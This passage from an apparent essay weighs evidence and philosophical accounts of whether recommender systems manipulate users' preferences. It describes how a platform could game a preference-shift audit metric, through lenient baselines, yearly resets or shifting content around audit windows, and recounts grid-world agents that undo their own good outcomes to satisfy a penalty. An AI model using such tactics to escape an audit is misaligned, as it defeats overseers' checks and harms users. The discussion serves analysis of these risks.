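| A rival that shows only outrage | 6.5 | 0 | 0.80 |

The alternating feed leaves the user with the same changed preferences as the feed under test, but takes eight rounds instead of four, and the 1.5 measures that delay. Over a hundred rounds, D against initial preferences would grow to 58.5, while D against the alternating feed would still be 1.5. An auditor who chose this baseline would therefore approve the preference change they were trying to detect.

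Initial preferences aren't necessarily the right baseline, because measuring from them also counts changes that an election would have caused anyway. But D may be small either because the recommender changed the user little or because the baseline would have changed the user too. An auditor can tell these cases apart by reporting where the baseline leaves the user, as the last column does.

### Value judgements in the baseline

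Carroll, Chan and colleagues raise a related problem with the "natural" shift. Without the recommender, users might have moved to the political left or right, or become more polarized. Treating that movement as safe is a political judgement, even though it looks like a technical setting. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021), a paper about penalizing AI systems for unwanted side effects, points out more generally that doing nothing is not always safe. Someone already sliding into conspiracy theories may be better off if the recommender intervenes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues add that using a natural-shift baseline means giving up on helping people improve beyond how they would have changed anyway.

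Carroll, Dragan and colleagues anticipate part of this in their 2022 paper. They say their list of safe shifts is incomplete, so the metric will penalize some harmless policies. They present a large D as a reason to investigate, and combine baselines because they don't trust any single one. They also point out that existing systems already involve a value judgement, since optimizing only for engagement attaches no penalty to preference change.

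This is a good defence of using D as a warning, but a weaker defence of using it to define manipulation, because D measured against initial preferences would be high for both the welcome discovery and the requested change.

### The assumed choice model

The method also depends on an assumed rule linking preferences to choices. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues argue that such an assumption is practically unavoidable, because preferences are hidden and many different preferences could explain the same clicks. They note that earlier simulations also assumed how preferences change. They tested their method with a wrong choice model, in which users' consistency varied differently across the circle, and the estimates stayed close to those of a benchmark given the true dynamics. Larger errors in the choice model led to worse predictions of choices, which a platform could use to improve its model.

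However, two choice models can predict clicks equally well but imply different things about what the user wants. In Kleinberg and colleagues' party example, a model that assumes people tend to choose what they value would treat a guest's urge for another handful of chips as a preference for chips, and predicting chip-eating more accurately wouldn't correct that error.

### Optimizing against the metric

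Once D affects what a company may deploy, the company has a reason to make D small, which it can do while still changing users' preferences. The easiest way is to choose a lenient baseline, such as a rival recommender that affects users similarly. Another is to reset the starting point each year. If each year's audit takes the preferences on 1 January as the initial ones, a user whom the recommender changed last year starts at 0.80, and another year of outrage content gives a D of 0.

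Timing within the audit also matters, because D registers a shift only when the recommender shows items that the shift affects. Suppose the recommender shows outrage for four rounds and gardening for the remaining six. The user's chance of clicking on outrage ends at 0.80, the same as if the recommender had shown outrage in all ten rounds. But D against initial preferences is 0.9 instead of 4.5, and the platform can return to showing outrage after the audit.

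Training against a penalty can produce similar results without anyone planning them. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied this in small grid worlds where a software agent earns rewards for a task and pays a penalty for departing from a baseline. The outcome depended on the baseline:

- With the starting state as the baseline, the agent took a dish off a sushi conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating is an irreversible change. A recommender with a strong penalty for departing from initial preferences could likewise work to stop a user from outgrowing them.
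- With inaction as the baseline, the agent rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected its reward, and put the vase back to break, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. A recommender that had taught someone to enjoy mathematics could similarly gain by undoing the lesson.
- A stepwise baseline asks only what would have happened without the latest action. This removes the reason to put the vase back, but it can miss delayed harm. If the agent puts a vase on the belt and it breaks later, the broken vase is by then part of the baseline.

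A stepwise version of D has the same fault in the gardening example. It compares the user's preferences in each round with what they would have been if the previous video had been about gardening. The difference is 0.15 in rounds two to five and zero afterwards, so D is 0.6. To fix this, Krakovna and colleagues project both states forward and compare their futures. For a recommender, this would require a good long-range model of the user.

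Carroll, Dragan and colleagues use several baselines, which offers some protection. With only the random-feed baseline, given the same weight as engagement, showing outrage throughout scores 6.5 + 5.1 = 11.6 and showing gardening throughout scores 5.0 + 5.0 = 10.0, so the penalized recommender would still choose outrage. Adding the user's initial preferences as a second baseline changes the scores to 13.6 for outrage and 15.0 for gardening, so the recommender would choose gardening. However, this cruder baseline also penalizes changes the user would welcome.

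### From simulated users to real data

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues concede that their results may not carry over to real people, whose preferences depend on beliefs about much more than the feed. They also built the simulation so that a long-horizon recommender would gain by shifting preferences, which not every real setting allows. They defend their method by noting that the learned model uses only slates and choices, which platforms already record. But the simulated logs were unusually informative because they came from policies with a lot of randomness, whereas a real platform's logs mostly show how people responded to items it expected them to click on.

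Researchers can also simulate users with language models. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 simulated users saw recommendations only for action and horror films. After about twenty pages, they tended to rate those genres higher and very different genres lower. However, a language model may have learned from text that people like what is familiar, so the result is weak evidence of how much real viewers' preferences would change.

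Netflix research by Zielnicki and colleagues comes closer to what an auditor needs. They fitted their model to 35 days of viewing by about two million US users in early 2025. A network turns each user's viewing history into a current preference state, and separate terms capture the boost a title gets from being recommended. To check the model, they ran an experiment with about a million users in each group, showing some categories more often and others less. The model's predictions of how viewing would shift between titles had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual shifts.

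That is good evidence that such models can predict the immediate effect of changing a feed. Preference change is harder to infer, because viewing records look the same whether someone has acquired a new taste or the model has only just detected an existing one. Zielnicki and colleagues say they were more interested in modelling how preferences evolve than in separating these two explanations, but a definition based on preference change depends on separating them. Their comparisons with other recommenders also swap the titles on offer without following how people's tastes would have developed over months of using the other system.

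Errors in estimating users' initial preferences can also produce a false shift. In the short-video experiment described earlier, *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* attributes the lasting rise in engagement to tastes the platform had underestimated. An auditor who used the platform's old estimates as the users' initial preferences would have found a positive D even if nobody's tastes had changed.

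## What experiments on real users show

Simulated users change in the ways their designers programmed, but experiments on people can show whether real users change too. Randomly assigning users to feeds also solves much of the baseline problem, because the group with the other feed provides an estimate of u₁*, the preferences users would otherwise have had. This estimate applies to the group's average, not to any single user, and the baseline still depends on what the other group saw.

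Random assignment satisfies the causation condition, but whether a study also shows a change in preferences depends on what the researchers measured. In *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) propose separately measuring what a recommender shows, what users engage with, and what users think. "What users think" covers both tastes and attitudes. A taste is a liking for a kind of item, such as jazz or outrage videos, and is what Zhu and colleagues mean by a preference. An attitude is an opinion about something outside the feed, such as a war or a political party. Habits, such as opening an app at 2 a.m., appear in the engagement data and can change while tastes and attitudes stay the same.

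### Displayed ratings and Amazon's books

In 2013 Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues published three laboratory experiments on anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift toward a number they have just seen. They raised or lowered a rating for a television programme or a joke, then showed it to participants as a recommender's prediction. Participants' own ratings shifted toward the displayed number. The displayed rating caused this shift, but the experiments measured what people reported right after watching or reading, and someone can rate a joke more highly without wanting more jokes like it.

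*An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, Jonathan Rystrøm's study of Amazon, uses real purchases' ratings over a much longer period. It applies a measure by Rakova and Chowdhury called barrier-to-exit, which is meant to capture how much effort it takes users to signal that they have lost interest in a category such as thrillers. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each period, add up the user's ratings, weighting each book by its relevance to the category: c = Σ m·r. Here r is the rating, from 1 to 5, and m is the relevance, from 0 to 1.
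2. Set an upper and a lower limit at two standard deviations above and below the user's recent average of c.
3. Find each stretch in which c goes from above the upper limit to below the lower one. Barrier-to-exit is the sum of the values of c in between.

If a reader's values on the way down are 6, 5 and 4, the barrier is 15. If another reader makes the same descent with only one value in between, a 5, the barrier is 5.

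Rystrøm applied this to Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018. After controlling for how many ratings each user gave, he found that the barrier grew by 1.8% a year (standard error 0.1 points), or about 43% over twenty years. The data contained about 15 million users, but only about 50,000 had rated enough books and changed enough for the measure to apply.

Rystrøm says that this is no "smoking gun", and it is far from one. The study doesn't establish causation, because it has no comparison group and Amazon's catalogue and customers changed a great deal in those years. Ratings are also only a small part of what Amazon's recommender learns from. A more basic problem is that the measure exists only for people who left a category. If a recommender kept someone reading thrillers forever, that person would not be in the sample, even though the worry about entrenched tastes is about people like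 them. The study also has no data on whether Amazon gained.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, users of X could choose between the default algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, used this option to run an experiment without the company's help. They paid active US users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed surveys before and after. Of these, 1,206 had used the chronological feed before the experiment and 3,759 the algorithmic one, so the experiment tested both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

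The table gives each effect in standard deviations, relative to people who stayed on their original feed. P is the probability of a difference at least this large if the feed had no effect.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 (P = 0.014) | −0.06 (P = 0.081) |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 (P = 0.016) | 0.04 (P = 0.150) |
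| Belief that investigating Trump is unacceptable | 0.08 (P = 0.026) | 0.00 (P = 0.992) |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 (P = 0.007) | 0.01 (P = 0.773) |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 (P = 0.824) | 0.00 (P = 0.883) |
| Following conservative activists | 0.19 (P = 0.010) | −0.01 (P = 0.790) |

Users who switched to the algorithmic feed were 5.5 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological feed to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 10.2). They were 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky (1.8 to 13.0). The feed caused these changes in attitude, though the effects are modest and the intervals wide.

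Switching the algorithm off reversed none of this. That part of the experiment had three times as many people, so a small sample doesn't explain the difference. Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain it. The algorithm showed more posts by conservative activists, and users who switched to it began following such accounts. As a result, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was 9 percentage points (2.6 to 15.5), or 60%, higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. If this is right, a chronological feed is a poor baseline for long-standing users.

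The evidence for this explanation is indirect because nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and later off again. The "on" and "off" results come from two groups who had chosen different feeds beforehand and may differ in ways the researchers could not measure. Gauthier and colleagues still found the asymmetry after adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics, but they accept that personality could contribute to it.

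This asymmetry matters for interpreting an earlier null result. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. According to Gauthier and colleagues, this lowered engagement and substantially changed the political content people saw, but had no detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes. The experiment tested only the effect of removing the algorithm. The algorithm may have had an effect years earlier that removing it couldn't undo, or Meta's algorithms may never have had the effect that X's did. Either way, both experiments are evidence against the idea that a chronological feed reverses an algorithm's political influence.

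The gain condition is harder to establish. People used X more with the algorithm on, but the posts it showed were also much more popular, averaging 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the chronological feed. Users might well have stayed longer for those posts even if their opinions hadn't changed. Establishing the gain condition requires knowing how much of the extra use came from the change in attitudes, and the experiment wasn't designed to separate that from the effect of showing more popular posts.

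### Moving hostile posts up and down

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed. They found that the ranking amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to the other side, and users said such posts made them feel worse. These findings are about what users saw and how they felt about it, and don't show that their preferences changed.

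*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested whether posts expressing partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes change how people feel about the other party. A browser extension intercepted each participant's X feed, used a language model to find these posts, and reordered the feed within about three seconds. The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with no changes to the feed for the first three. The 1,256 participants who finished were each in one of two parallel trials, which had separate control groups.

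| | Fewer hostile posts (727 people) | More hostile posts (529 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts, compared with control | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth toward the other party, 0–100, after the trial | +2.1 (0.2 to 4.1) | −2.5 (−4.8 to −0.2) |
| Anger while using the feed, 0–100 | −5.1 (−7.7 to −2.4) | +5.1 (2.1 to 8.2) |

A change of two degrees on a hundred-degree scale is small, although Piccardi and colleagues calculate that it equals about three years of the recent rise in hostility between American parties. Both confidence intervals come close to zero, but the effects point in opposite directions, as they should if the posts caused them. Most participants (74%) noticed no impact on their experience of X, so they were less likely to be giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

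The effect on anger didn't show up in the survey taken the day after the trial ended, so it was probably short-lived. The effect on warmth did, but a survey taken that soon can't show how long it lasted. In a comment published by Science Media Centre Spain, an expert cautioned that the trial took place in a heated election season, among people whose feeds were already full of politics.

The same comment suggests that earlier large experiments may have had mixed results because changing the ideological mix of a feed often does little, while changing the amount of animosity has a measurable effect. Gauthier and colleagues' null result on hostility between parties fits this pattern. Piccardi and colleagues, however, changed the ranking themselves, so their experiment shows that a ranking can change attitudes but not how much X's own ranking had changed them.

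The researchers found no significant effect on engagement. This is weak evidence that there was no effect, because people reposted 1.07% of posts in feeds with more hostility and 0.52% in the control group, and the trial couldn't distinguish even that difference from chance. In an exploratory analysis, political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. The team later published a revised version of the paper in *Science* as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. According to the technology news site The Decoder, people whose feeds had less hostility spent slightly less time on X. If so, hostile posts benefit the platform by keeping people on it longer, but they could do this without changing users' attitudes.

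### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, recruited 8,883 people for four experiments on a site built to look like YouTube, using real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In the first three experiments, participants watched an opening video and then chose each later one from four recommendations, up to five videos in all. Three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video just watched in the slanted version, compared with two in the balanced version. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average.

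With slanted recommendations, conservatives chose liberal videos 12 percentage points less often than with balanced ones, and liberals chose them 6 points more often. But choosing at random from the slanted recommendations would also have produced a shift of about 12 points, so the change in what people watched is not evidence that their tastes changed.

Attitudes hardly changed. The researchers scored policy views from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative) and could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04. Nearly all the estimates were indistinguishable from zero. The two exceptions were in the third experiment, where slanted recommendations raised the scores of conservatives by 0.03 and of moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05. In the fourth experiment, the researchers played fixed sequences of videos that either became more extreme or didn't, and the increase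 in extremity had no detectable effect.

These null results deserve some weight because the survey could pick up persuasion when it happened. Among moderates, the side taken by the opening video affected attitudes, in some cases by two or three times the smallest effect of the algorithm that the researchers could reliably detect. Liu and colleagues also point out that 23 minutes of exposure is long for this kind of research. The median in the comparable studies they reviewed was 101 seconds, and some of those studies found strong effects.

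However, unlike YouTube's, the recommendations didn't adapt to each viewer's history, and the researchers stress that they can't rule out effects over months or in a small, susceptible group. They also describe a longer experiment by Haroon and colleagues on more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users. Nudges toward balanced news changed what those users watched but again had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

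Watch time did change in two of the comparisons. With slanted recommendations, moderates who started with a liberal video watched for 7.3 minutes longer in one experiment, and moderates who started with a conservative video watched for 4.9 minutes less in another. Slanted recommendations can therefore raise or lower engagement while barely changing attitudes, so a rise in engagement alone doesn't show that preferences have shifted.

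### A sleep campaign that raised night-time use

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* reports the strongest evidence of a lasting gain, from a field experiment. In 2022 a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users had 28 celebrities record videos telling viewers it was late and they should go to sleep. For a random tenth of registered users, the recommender raised the scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. until one appeared in the user's feed. The campaign lasted about a week, and the researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

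Night-time use rose by 14.75% during the campaign, and total use by 2.18%. Total use stayed about 1% higher for six more weeks. Night-time use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign, although each user had received at most one boosted video and only 18% of the treatment group saw a reminder.

According to the researchers, the campaign revealed an underestimated taste for celebrity content. After the campaign ended, these users' feeds contained more of the categories that celebrity fans tend to watch, such as games and anime, and less news and farming. A reminder that users later forgot would not explain such a broad and lasting change.

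It is less clear whether tastes also changed. The researchers considered whether the videos worked as advertisements for celebrity content, and looked at the share of recommended videos that people played. That share rose in almost every category, which could mean that the recommender had become better at choosing videos within each category or that users had come to like more of them. Habit is a third possible explanation, since people who stay up late for a week may keep doing so. The experiment shows only that changing the recommender increased engagement.

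### What bots and short trials miss

Many audits of recommenders use bots, which are automated accounts that watch or click according to a fixed rule. Bots are cheap to run and need no cooperation from the platform. These audits can show how a recommender responds to behaviour. Liu and colleagues cite one audit with 100,000 bots, which found that YouTube directed right-wing users to extreme content, and another in which YouTube's recommendations quickly stopped reflecting an extremist viewing history once the bot switched to moderate videos.

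Neither kind of audit can show preference change, because a bot that follows a fixed rule has the same "preferences" at the end as at the start. Whatever the recommender does, u₁ = u₀, so the change condition cannot be met. In the gardening example, an audit using a bot with a fixed 0.2 chance of clicking on outrage would detect that the recommender shows outrage, but not that a person's chance of clicking on it rises to 0.8.

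Bots can also misrepresent what people see. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani warn that bots with rigid habits can greatly overstate how much extreme content a platform recommends, because real people are less single-minded. Bots could also understate exposure, since a recommender that adapts to clicks might stop showing outrage to a bot whose response doesn't grow but keep showing it to a person whose response does.

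Experiments on people avoid this problem but are usually short. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) lists short observation windows among the main limits of online experiments, along with platform policies and the difficulty of running them at scale. If each session on a video site moved someone's attitudes by 0.002 on the scale that Liu and colleagues used, the effect would be a tenth of the smallest they could reliably detect, but a hundred sessions would add up to 0.2. An average can also hide rare effects. If 1% of users moved by 0.5 and nobody else moved, the average would change by only 0.005.

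Small effects may not accumulate, though. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani expect any feedback loop to level off, because people have limited time and other sources of information. Some effects also fade, as the anger in Piccardi and colleagues' trial seems to have done, so a short trial overstates their long-run size. The arithmetic shows that these experiments can't rule out large, slow effects, but it isn't evidence that such effects exist.

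### A study that could meet all three conditions

None of these experiments shows that a recommender changed users' preferences and gained engagement as a result. Gauthier and colleagues come closest. They found a change in attitudes and a rise in use, but it is unknown whether the two are connected.

To show that tastes have changed, researchers would have to measure them outside the personalized feed. They could offer everyone the same menu of items at the start, at the end and again some months later, and ask people what they think of their choices. Using the same menu would avoid the problem that Liu and colleagues' slanted menus illustrate. To show that the recommender caused the change, researchers would have to assign people to recommenders at random, for months rather than days. The participants should include people new to the platform, since the X experiment suggests that long-standing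 users may already have been affected.

To test the gain condition, researchers could show both groups the same items after the main period, using those that the recommender under test would pick. If the group it had influenced engages more with them, the difference estimates E − E*, the engagement gained from the preference shift. The items would have to be fixed in advance. Otherwise the recommender would use what it had learned about each user to choose better items, and the sleep campaign shows how long such a gain can last. Familiarity could still distort the comparison, since one group would have seen much more of this material before.

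Outside researchers can do only parts of this. Piccardi and colleagues' extension worked only in desktop browsers, and they had to take the extra hostile posts from other participants' feeds because they couldn't access all of X's posts. Gauthier and colleagues had to rely mostly on people's own reports of which feed they had used. A platform can also change its algorithm during a study without telling anyone. Working with the company would solve these problems, but readers would have to trust a study that depended on the company's cooperation.

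Liu and colleagues also had trouble finding enough participants, and think they were near the limit of what survey panels can supply for such time-consuming work. The Chinese platform, by contrast, enrolled a tenth of its registered users in an experiment on bedtime reminders and recorded everything they watched for the next two months. To measure changes in preferences, it would only have needed to survey what users liked before and after, and to show both groups the same videos for a period.

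## Whether manipulation requires an intention

Even an experiment that met all three conditions would show only what a recommender did to its users. Many philosophers think manipulation also requires that someone intend it. They developed their accounts mostly for people who manipulate other people, where the intention is easy to find. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago plants a handkerchief to make Othello believe that his wife, Desdemona, is unfaithful. These accounts are harder to apply to recommenders, because a recommender can change what people want without anyone intending that change.

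### What a manipulator has to intend

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentional, covert influence on someone's decisions that exploits weaknesses in how the person decides. Nearly everyone shares some of these weaknesses, such as a tendency to follow the crowd. Others are personal, such as a particular fear or a shortage of money. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported that Facebook could detect when teenagers felt insecure. Facebook said it had never used this ability to target advertisements. If Facebook's statement is true, the company did not manipulate the teenagers under this definition, because it knew of a vulnerability but did not exploit it.

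The philosopher Robert Noggle starts from standards for beliefs, desires and emotions. For example, a belief should fit the evidence, and fear should fit the danger. On the account he first gave in 1996, to act manipulatively is to try to make someone fall short of these standards. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) calls this approach "influencer-centered" because it defines manipulation by what the influencer is trying to do. On this account, Iago would not have been manipulating Othello by telling him that Desdemona was unfaithful if he had sincerely believed it, even though it was false.

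Noggle's 2025 book *Manipulation* develops this into the Mistake Account, according to which all ordinary manipulation works by inducing mistakes. A 2026 article, *The Mistake Account of Manipulation*, discusses the account's four main elements. The account covers pressure as well as trickery. Someone who gives in to nagging, for example, acts against their better judgement, as if a little peace and quiet were worth far more than it is.

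The legal scholar Cass Sunstein offers eight definitions in *Defining Manipulation* (2025), the opening chapter of his book *Manipulation*, and doubts that any single one covers every case. Two of them differ only in whether they mention intention. One describes influence that "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice", and the other adds that the influencer must intend to affect thought or action. The definition Sunstein thinks may be best for policy and law includes this requirement.

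The added intention is slight, though. Anyone who builds a recommender intends to affect what people do, since a click is an action. Sunstein describes a platform that by default shows people whatever keeps them online, conspiracy theories for some and make-up for others, although many would choose something else on reflection. He says this can be a kind of trickery, without asking whether anyone at the platform intended to trick people.

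So a definition that requires intention also has to specify what the manipulator intends. It could be any of these:

- to get the user to do something, such as click;
- to change what the user wants;
- to do either by a defective route, such as exploiting a weakness or causing a mistake.

Nearly all developers of recommender systems intend to get clicks. Far fewer intend to change users' preferences, and even fewer would admit to wanting to exploit users' weaknesses.

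Marcia Baron, another philosopher, requires less than Noggle does. On her account, manipulators must aim to get someone to do something, but they needn't see themselves as manipulating. It is enough that they are reckless about the means, with too little concern for the other person as someone who makes their own decisions. Kate Manne doesn't require any awareness. In her example, Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her, without consciously wanting to make them feel guilty, and Manne judges this to be manipulation. A defender of the intention requirement could answer that Joan has an unconscious aim. The example seems to show that manipulators can be unaware of what they are doing, but not that they can manipulate without an aim.

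An analogy in Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised in 2026) helps explain why intention seems to matter. Jones is on a train so crowded that passengers can't help bumping into each other, and he takes advantage of this to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse him. Similarly, every feed changes people somehow, as Carroll, Dragan and colleagues note, but that doesn't excuse a platform for choosing a feed because of how it changes them.

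### The argument about machines

If manipulation requires an intention, it seems to follow that recommenders never manipulate:

1. Manipulation requires that the manipulator has an intention.
2. Recommender systems have no intentions.
3. Therefore recommender systems do not manipulate.

If manipulation requires an intention and recommender systems have none, then recommenders do not manipulate their users, but the people behind them still might. Someone who thinks manipulation does happen on these platforms can accept this conclusion and look for the intention in designers or firms. They can also reject a premise, by arguing that recommenders do have intentions, at least in some functional sense, or that manipulation does not require one.

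### Placing the intention in people

The simplest of these responses is that people manipulate users, with the recommender as their tool. Mondragón Briseño's master's thesis, *Hidden Intentions Behind Recommender Systems* (2024), takes this approach and assumes that designers or owners pass an explicit intention on to the system.

Such intentions sometimes become public. In 2012 Facebook's data scientists altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week to test whether they could affect users' emotions. Sunstein recounts that people who saw fewer negative posts then wrote fewer themselves. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, cites Sean Parker, Facebook's former president, who said that those who built the site knew they were exploiting "a vulnerability in human psychology". But Klenk adds that even here, what Parker or the company intended is only tenuously connected to what happened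 to any particular user.

Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson describe a case with no such intention in *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a post on a Cardiff University blog. An engineer at Instagram builds an algorithm to suggest videos and advertisements that will interest people. It measures interest by viewing time and by clicks on advertisements. After some training, it shows far-right videos urging insurrection, along with advertisements for guns, to Americans of all political views. Some viewers sympathize with the videos, while others find them repulsive but can't look away. Both groups watch and click a lot because they either fantasize about an insurrection or fear one.

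Something seems to have manipulated the fearful viewers into watching, and perhaps into buying a gun. But the engineer expected the algorithm to find things people were already interested in, and did not foresee this. If this was manipulation, the engineer's intentions don't explain it.

Baron's account makes the case less clear-cut. The engineer did aim to get people to watch, so the question is whether the engineer was reckless about how the system did so. In 2012 an engineer might not have thought of the risk. Since then, warnings such as Russell's have been widely read, and an engineer who now trains a system on viewing time and never checks what it shows is taking a known risk. But one can always imagine an outcome that nobody had warned about, and the fearful viewers would be in the same position.

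Perhaps the intention belongs to the firm rather than to any individual. In Jongepier and Klenk's collection *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), Massimiliano Cappuccio, Constantine Sandis and Austin Wyatt argue that manipulation driven by engagement is emergent, more like collective action, and can't be traced to any one agent's intentions. One team might choose viewing time as the target, a second might supply the data and a third might decide which version to keep, with none of them wanting viewers to buy guns. If the firm still "intends" the result, this must be because of how the organization works, since nobody in it has that intention. We could then attribute intentions to the software on the same grounds.

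### Speaking as if the system had intentions

Whether recommenders lack intentions depends on the definition of intention, and an algorithm can satisfy some of the looser formal definitions. In their chapter of the same collection, Pepp and colleagues set out a less ambitious option, which is to speak as though machines could manipulate while accepting that they literally can't. People already speak this way when they say that a thermometer tells them the temperature. Doing so may help them predict what a system will do. It can also open the system to moral criticism, so that people can discuss its harms, who should answer for them and how to regulate the system.

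If recommenders manipulate only metaphorically, a ban on manipulation doesn't literally apply to them, which is a problem for anyone drafting a rule. Such metaphors can also mislead. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024), another of Klenk's posts, defends the metaphor that YouTube's recommender "wants" people to spend more time on the site, because this reflects what the system optimizes. By that standard, it would be wrong to say that the myopic recommender in the incidental shift "wants" to make its user fonder of outrage, because later clicks don't affect its choice.

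### Dropping the intention

The remaining response is that manipulation never required an intention. Anne Barnhill keeps Noggle's standards but drops his requirement that the manipulator be attempting to make someone fall short of them. She defines manipulation as direct influence that makes someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for such states, typically against the person's own interest. Allen Wood allows for manipulation without a manipulator and thinks that advertising as a social institution manipulates people. Pepp and colleagues point out that Facebook's advertising algorithm would qualify on Barnhill's definition whenever it leads someone to want shoes they can't afford, or to believe that a diet will work when their own experience should have taught them otherwise.

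Such definitions are too broad. Pepp and colleagues imagine Daniel, who is three months sober and has left a relationship built on drinking. He sees a stranger who looks like his ex-partner and suddenly longs to get drunk. The stranger's appearance has bypassed Daniel's reasoning and given him a desire that is bad for him, but the stranger hasn't manipulated him. Similarly, a streak of mud doesn't manipulate a superstitious walker who mistakes it for a crack in the pavement. To Pepp and colleagues, saying that the stranger and the mud manipulate people sounds like a figure of speech.

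They instead propose the further condition that a behaviour or feature manipulates people only if it exists or occurs partly because it tends to influence people in the relevant way. The stranger's appearance doesn't meet this condition, since its effect on Daniel doesn't explain why the stranger looks that way. The Instagram algorithm meets it because it shows the videos partly for their tendency to get people to watch more than they would rationally have chosen to. Joan's presents also meet it, since their tendency to make relatives feel guilty helps to explain why she gives them.

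This is close to the repair considered earlier for Zhu and colleagues' definition, that the gain must explain the influence. Pepp and colleagues reach it by asking what an account without intentions needs in order to exclude accidents. Two quite different definitions therefore need much the same repair, which is some evidence that it is the right one.

Whether the recommender is manipulating the user still depends on which influence is meant. In the incidental shift, it recommends outrage content because that gets clicks now. If the user clicks from a gut reaction that bypasses their judgement, the recommender may well be manipulating what they watch. But it isn't manipulating their preferences, because it doesn't select content for its effect on those preferences.

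The word "partly" is also less precise than it sounds. Suppose a long-horizon recommender serves the same user. Over ten rounds, outrage gets 2.75 more expected clicks than gardening, and the change in the user's preferences accounts for 1.75 of these, or nearly two thirds. Without that change, outrage would still be ahead by 1.0, and the recommender would still show it. Someone applying the condition would have to decide whether what matters is the change's share of the advantage or its effect on the choice.

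### Functions nobody intended

Klenk also replaces intention, but with function. Hearts pump blood because pumping kept animals alive, and nobody had to intend it. Similarly, a recommender can come to show outrage because training rewarded it for doing so. The influence on users is then not an accident, even though nobody planned it. A heart also makes a thumping sound, but the sound is a by-product because it does nothing for the animal. In the incidental shift, the change in preferences is a by-product in the same way.

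Having a function can't be sufficient for manipulation, since honest advice has one too. Klenk therefore adds that a manipulator is indifferent to whether the influence reveals reasons to the person, meaning that the aim of revealing reasons doesn't explain the choice of means. In an example he borrows from Moti Gorin, a politician gives voters good arguments, but only because she calculates that arguments will win the election. On Klenk's view she is manipulating them, because she would use anything else that worked better. YouTube's recommender is in the same position. It might show someone an extremist video, and it selects videos without regard to whether the person has any reason to watch them.

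Klenk's *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022) compares this to the difference between lying and bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. A liar wants people to believe something false, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether what they say is true. The comparison suits recommenders well because it doesn't require assuming that the software has a hidden plan.

The indifference view counts too much as manipulation. A myopic recommender that shows only gardening videos to a gardening enthusiast picks them because they get clicks. It reveals no reasons either, so it counts as manipulative, although it changes nothing about the user. The welcome discovery counts as well, since the recommender picked jazz for the same kind of reason. Outside computing, even a lullaby would count, because its function is to send a child to sleep and it doesn't do this by giving reasons.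 Klenk can accept some of these results, because he doesn't think manipulation is always for bad ends. But if every recommender trained on engagement manipulates with every recommendation, the word doesn't distinguish the learned shift from a gardening feed. Klenk himself says that avoiding an overly broad classification of generative AI systems remains "a key challenge".

One of his suggestions for applying the view is to compare the method someone chose with the method they would have chosen if they had aimed to reveal reasons. This might clear the gardening feed of manipulation, if a recommender designed to serve the user's reasons would have shown the same videos. Unfortunately, it would also clear Gorin's politician, who gives the same speeches an honest colleague would have given. The comparison covers only the output, while the indifference view is about why that output was chosen.

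It is also unclear whether software can be indifferent in a way that deserves criticism. *Interpersonal Manipulation*, another defence of the view, describes manipulators as negligent because they violate a norm about what people should intend when they influence others. This explains how people can manipulate unintentionally. But a recommender that can't have the right intention can't be blamed for lacking it. In the case of a platform, the charge of negligence seems to apply to the people who decided what to train the system for.

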